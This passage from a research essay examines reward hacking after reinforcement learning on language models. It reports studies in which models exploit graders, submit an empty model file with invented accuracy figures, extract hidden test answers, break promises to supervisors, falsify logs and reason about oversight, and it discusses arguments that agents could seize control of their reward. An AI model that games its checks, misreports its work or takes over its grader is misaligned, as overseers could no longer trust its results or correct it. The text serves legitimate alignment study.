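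The protection covers only events that are simple to describe and that no mentor has yet caused. If a mentor edits the grade file even once, the protection no longer covers that event. As with the other guarantees, the agent's list of hypotheses has to include the true environment, and its ideal prior is uncomputable. Mentors may also have to keep working much longer than "vanishing frequency" suggests. In Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule for their performance theorem, the chance of a random handover at step t is t^(−1/3), and each handover lasts ln t ÷ (6 × (1 − γ)) steps. With γ at 0.9, mentors would still be in charge about 19% of the time around the millionth step. With γ at 0.999, the value at which the office assistant had reason to reprogram the keyboard, they would be in charge about 96% of the time.

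## What reinforcement learning does to language models trained first by imitation

The cautious imitator and the agent that avoids novelty exist only in theory. Companies build language models by training a model to imitate human text and then applying RL to it. Researchers have begun to measure the same models at different points in this process, which gives some evidence of how much of an imitator's advantage remains after RL.

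### Where reward enters

A language model of 2026 typically goes through four kinds of training, though developers vary the order and often mix them.

| Stage | What the developer supplies | Where reward enters |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | A vast collection of text | Nowhere |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers from people or from stronger models | Only through the choice of examples |
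| RL on human preferences | Prompts, and people's comparisons of pairs of answers | A network trained on the comparisons scores each answer |
| RL on tasks with automatic graders | Maths problems, programming tasks and the like | A program or another model scores each attempt |

In the office, the assistant first learns to predict millions of letters by all sorts of people, then learns to copy the clerk's replies. Next, managers compare pairs of its replies, and a separate network learns to predict which one they will prefer. RL then trains the assistant to give replies that this network scores highly. Finally, the assistant reconciles accounts, and a script checks the totals. The argument that an imitator has no reward to seize applies to the first stage. It also applies to the second if people wrote the examples and nobody selected them by score.

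The last stage brings a model closest to its grader, because the model often works for many steps with tools that read and change files, and the grader's files may be in the same workspace. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, notes that SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, puts test files where the agent can reach them.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) dates the spread of RL with automatic graders to DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and counts the small models of late 2024 as the last generation without it. Its experiments on reward hacking use two of those older models, because a newer model's earlier RL training could distort the results.

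Developers of the largest models publish little about how they divide computing power between training stages. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, say leading laboratories are massively scaling up RL. RL's share of computing power may be a poor guide to its effect, since *From Rebound to Remedy* studied reward hacking in runs of only 200 RL steps.

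### The same models before and after

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the same base model, V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero by applying RL directly. Thaman gave both models tasks such as processing data and searching logs, each with a shortcut available. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap appeared in all four families of task.

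In one task, R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, inferred that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

Each model attempted 40 single tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks. If every task in a chain counts separately, each model attempted 180 tasks, and the published rates correspond to 1 exploit by V3 and 25 by R1-Zero. The difference is large, but it comes from one pair of models, and Thaman warns that they differ in all their training after the base model, not only in RL.

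RL does not always lead a model to exploit such tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did in Thaman's tests. But models with exploit rates near zero on the original tasks exploited harder versions more often, and Thaman suggests that their later training suppresses hacking only when they can find an honest solution. Simple changes to the environment, such as removing the folder that held the grader's data, cut exploits by 88% without reducing task success.

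Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations that included a few cheats, then trained them by RL on number puzzles. At each stage, they tested the models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B exploited the visible tests 4% of the time as a base model and 41% after RL. Qwen2.5-7B went from 3% to 38%. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% after RL, so nearly all of its increase came during RL. The cheating also spread to tasks where it had not been rewarded.

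In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the grader was a language model rather than a test script, and it marked medical and scientific answers against a checklist. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, its scores rose sharply during training, while scores from a panel of reference graders rose much less and levelled off. The panel also rejected some of the credit that the model being trained had newly begun to earn on checklist items. A stronger grader lowered the share rejected but never brought it to zero.

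A penalty for departing from the imitator can prevent this, but it can also block useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes RL on coding tasks with a grader that models could fool. Without a penalty, the model hacked 49.8% of the time when its instructions gave it the programmer's role it had played in training. A strong penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within three points of its level before RL, so most of the gain from RL disappeared too. A KL penalty discourages useful new skills as well as new cheats, because the imitator rarely produced either. The paper's own method, which penalises only what the model's default character would rarely write, suppressed hacking even in the programmer's role.

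Learning to hack may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. According to Thaman, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) found that a model that learned to hack in coding environments could go on to fake good intentions and commit acts resembling sabotage, and that some countermeasures reduced this.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran some of the same tests on versions of its o3 model saved during RL and found no such misbehaviour. Successful hacking had stayed very rare in that stretch of training. The two results are consistent if learning to hack causes the wider misbehaviour and RL without successful hacking doesn't.

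### When cheating spoils the measurement

METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the number of hours skilled humans need for tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. METR (2026) could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often.

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
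| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but said that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate.

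This evaluation can't isolate the effect of RL, because METR did not test GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But RL that rewards every passing attempt would reinforce cheating, because it counts cheats as successes, as the bottom row of the table does. Scored that way, the model looks at least 24 times as capable as it does when cheats count as failures.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions at their request.

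Two months later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents which broke into another company's systems during an evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding the evaluation's scorer.

### Habit or aim

All of this is evidence of reward hacking, which a model can do without aiming at reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the best-known reason to distinguish the two. RL strengthens whatever computation produced a rewarded action, so it leaves behind habits that were rewarded in the past. If an assistant has never edited the grade file, RL has never strengthened the thought of doing so, however large the reward would have been.

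*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues' shorter account of their study, gives an example of such a habit. A model might learn to always mark difficult tests so that the testing program skips them, without considering who gives the reward. They add that a model may still behave well even if it does reason about its grader.

Turner's point is compatible with a model learning a habit that amounts to an aim: working out what the grader rewards and then doing it. If training includes a hundred kinds of task, a trick that helps with one kind is reinforced only on that kind, while this habit can be reinforced on all of them. Whether RL produces the habit depends on whether the model ever starts to reason this way during training, and a model pretrained on a lot of text about graders and tests has plenty of material for such reasoning.

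In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen's simplest answer to Turner was that it would take tremendous evidence to show that a system not trying to get reward would still get far more of it than any person could. The interviewer offered evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet few people plan their lives around doing so.

Cohen replied that evolution is slow and selects only on what happens in real lives. Sperm banks are recent, so evolution has not had time to adapt people to them. An RL algorithm with a learned model of the world could simulate sperm banks and adjust the policy before the agent encounters one.

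That answer works well for the agents in his theory, but less well for today's language models. Their reinforcement learning mostly scores attempts at actual tasks, as evolution selects on actual lives. Developers can add a new kind of task when a model pursues the wrong thing, but only if they notice it.

Cohen also considered agents that settle on the wrong goal. An agent in a video game has always found the star at the right-hand edge of the screen, so it may have learned to head right or to seek the star. When the star moves, Cohen said, a rational agent tries whichever goal seems more plausible and updates immediately. An agent that can't do this will be less capable, so he expects advanced agents to keep considering several hypotheses about reward.

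A habit and an aim lead to the same actions as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model different beliefs about their grader by training each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred a compact way of building lists in Python, while OpenAI's leadership preferred explicit loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences, and both copies then wrote code.

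Grader gap = how often the first copy uses the compact style − how often the second copy does

If the first copy writes compactly 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A fixed habit would produce no gap, because neither copy has received any reward for either style since the documents changed its beliefs. The documents also never show an AI system obeying the grader, so the copies can't be imitating that behaviour.

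The documents had to contrast two authorities. In early trials they described only one, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership agreed with whatever the documents said, even when the documents were about a made-up European law.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved during RL for capability, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as RL continued. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set other authorities against each other.

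They also tested honesty. To complete one task, the model had to break an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack. That model's average grader gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a weaker hacking model built on Kimi K2.5.

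This is the best evidence so far that RL can strengthen something more general than a set of tricks, but it is a limited test of the imitation argument. The early version had already been through some RL, so the results include no purely imitative model for comparison. The versions of o3 also had no safety training, the tests mostly concerned code, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one authority.

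Imitation can produce the same disposition. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one that pleased the grader, one that pleased the user and one that pleased OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which of the three each version pleased.

Following a grader's preferences also falls well short of taking control of the grader. The two versions of o3 did open or search for a grading script in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to elicit this behaviour. Højmark and colleagues expect that a reward-seeker might in the extreme try to seize the reward process, but none of their experiments gave a model the means and the months of time that Cohen's argument assumes.

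### What models write about their graders

Many models reason in writing before they answer, and OpenAI has tracked how often this reasoning considers grading or oversight from outside the scenario, which it calls metagaming. During the RL run behind o3, the share of alignment-test attempts in which the model explicitly mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment training. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on engineering tasks. In at least one scenario it rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain that rise.

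The rate of misaligned actions rose in some of the alignment scenarios and stayed about as high as before in others. In one scenario, the model had to give a safety board a copy of survey answers that it had already submitted in private, and it could falsify the copy. The model reasoned increasingly about oversight and reward in this scenario, while its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended close to where it started. This is only weak evidence that a model can reason more about its graders without acting worse, because the rate was high throughout.

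Later alignment training had mixed effects. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another scenario, where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI does not know whether the model in the first scenario stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

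Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal signals detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic also found internal representations of graders in Claude Fable 5. When its researchers pushed that model's signals away from these representations, the model's training reward fell, so the representations were helping it earn reward.

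It is harder to tell whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model entering alignment training that reasoned at length about what its testers would want it to think they wanted. The reasoning had so many layers that the text could support nearly any interpretation. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both motives as reward-seeking. Cohen's argument doesn't depend on the distinction either, since an agent that wants control of its reward as a means will still try to get it.

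### Getting by without RL

Developers could avoid all this by dropping RL if they had another way to make models well behaved and capable. Safety pretraining is a proposal for making them well behaved. Developers add many examples of AI systems behaving well to a base model's training text, and label good and bad conduct with special tags. At deployment, they have the model continue text tagged "good". In the experiments that supporters cite, this worked markedly better than fine-tuning on such examples after pretraining.

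Supporters of imitation learning argue that RL sets a learner against a rater, and that the learner will find any mistake the rater makes. Text prediction has no rater to exploit, so in familiar situations bad behavior should stay about as common as in the training examples.

The tags rely on a judge. Suppose 100 of 10,000 timesheets contain padded hours and the judge catches 90. The other 9,910 are tagged "good", including 10 that are padded, so an imitator asked for "good" timesheets pads about one in a thousand. RL with the same judge as its grader could make the kind of padding in those 10 far more common, because the judge misses it and it may earn more reward than honest reporting.

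One supporter adds that a model that behaves well only 90% of the time could be part of a more reliable system, for example one that takes a majority vote. If three such models erred independently, at least two would behave well 97.2% of the time. But copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes on the same letters, and when they do, voting adds little.

Safety pretraining can replace RL on human preferences but not RL on graded tasks, which developers use to make models more capable. A base model that behaves well might still go through that stage, and supporters of safety pretraining have no assurance that its good behavior would last.

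*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a different route to capability. Its "Scientist AI" would form theories that explain observations and answer questions by weighing those theories, with explicit uncertainty. It would neither act in the world nor try to please anyone. Unlike an imitator, it could in principle surpass the people whose records it learned from, because a theory can explain the records better than their authors did. Its safety would depend on the predictor having no incentive to choose answers for their effects, which the consequence-invariant training described earlier is meant to ensure.

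Such a system only answers questions, but the firm wants its invoices paid. Someone could write a small program that repeatedly queries the system for the action that would bring the highest grades over the next year, then carries out that action. The predictor and the program together would select actions for future reward, so Cohen's argument would apply to them even though no training step used RL. Bengio and colleagues intend a guardrail to block harmful actions in such arrangements, and whether it blocked tampering would depend on how well it estimated the harm tampering would do.

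Critics of imitation say that useful systems must learn things their demonstrators never knew. In one online discussion, a critic used the example of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess. If its developers stopped training at a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and trained a transformer on records of its improvement up to that point, the critic felt strongly that the transformer could not continue to 3500 without further changes to its weights. A person working on a hard problem improves over weeks and months, but the critic thought an imitator reproduces only the kind of learning that takes seconds.

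Another participant thought a language model could write out chess or Go positions as text, look several moves ahead, revise its estimates, and learn from predicting the revised versions. This would be slow, but it would need no separate search program. Algorithm distillation already achieves something similar on small tasks. However, it imitates the learning recorded in its training data, and it hasn't shown the long extrapolation that the critic doubted.

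The critic also argued that if developers add a separate method of learning on the job, the resulting system is only partly an imitator, and its safety depends on what the added method trains it towards. The critic imagined a Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who were always kind to the ghosts. If RL then trains the player further with the game's score as the reward, the kindness will soon disappear.

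The defender of imitation proposed keeping prediction as the only objective and improving the algorithms until they copy people faithfully over much longer stretches, including how people learn. The argument about incentives would still hold, at least for training on finished records. Nobody has built such a system, and the defender conceded that AI systems might start to improve themselves by other means first.

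An imitator of that kind would also follow praise, grades and pay about as much as people do. An imitator that ignored such feedback would be easier to trust but less useful. Cohen accepted part of this drawback in the Hear This Idea interview, saying that agents that don't see reward once deployed will be of limited use in some contexts, because they can't find out which of several goals was intended.
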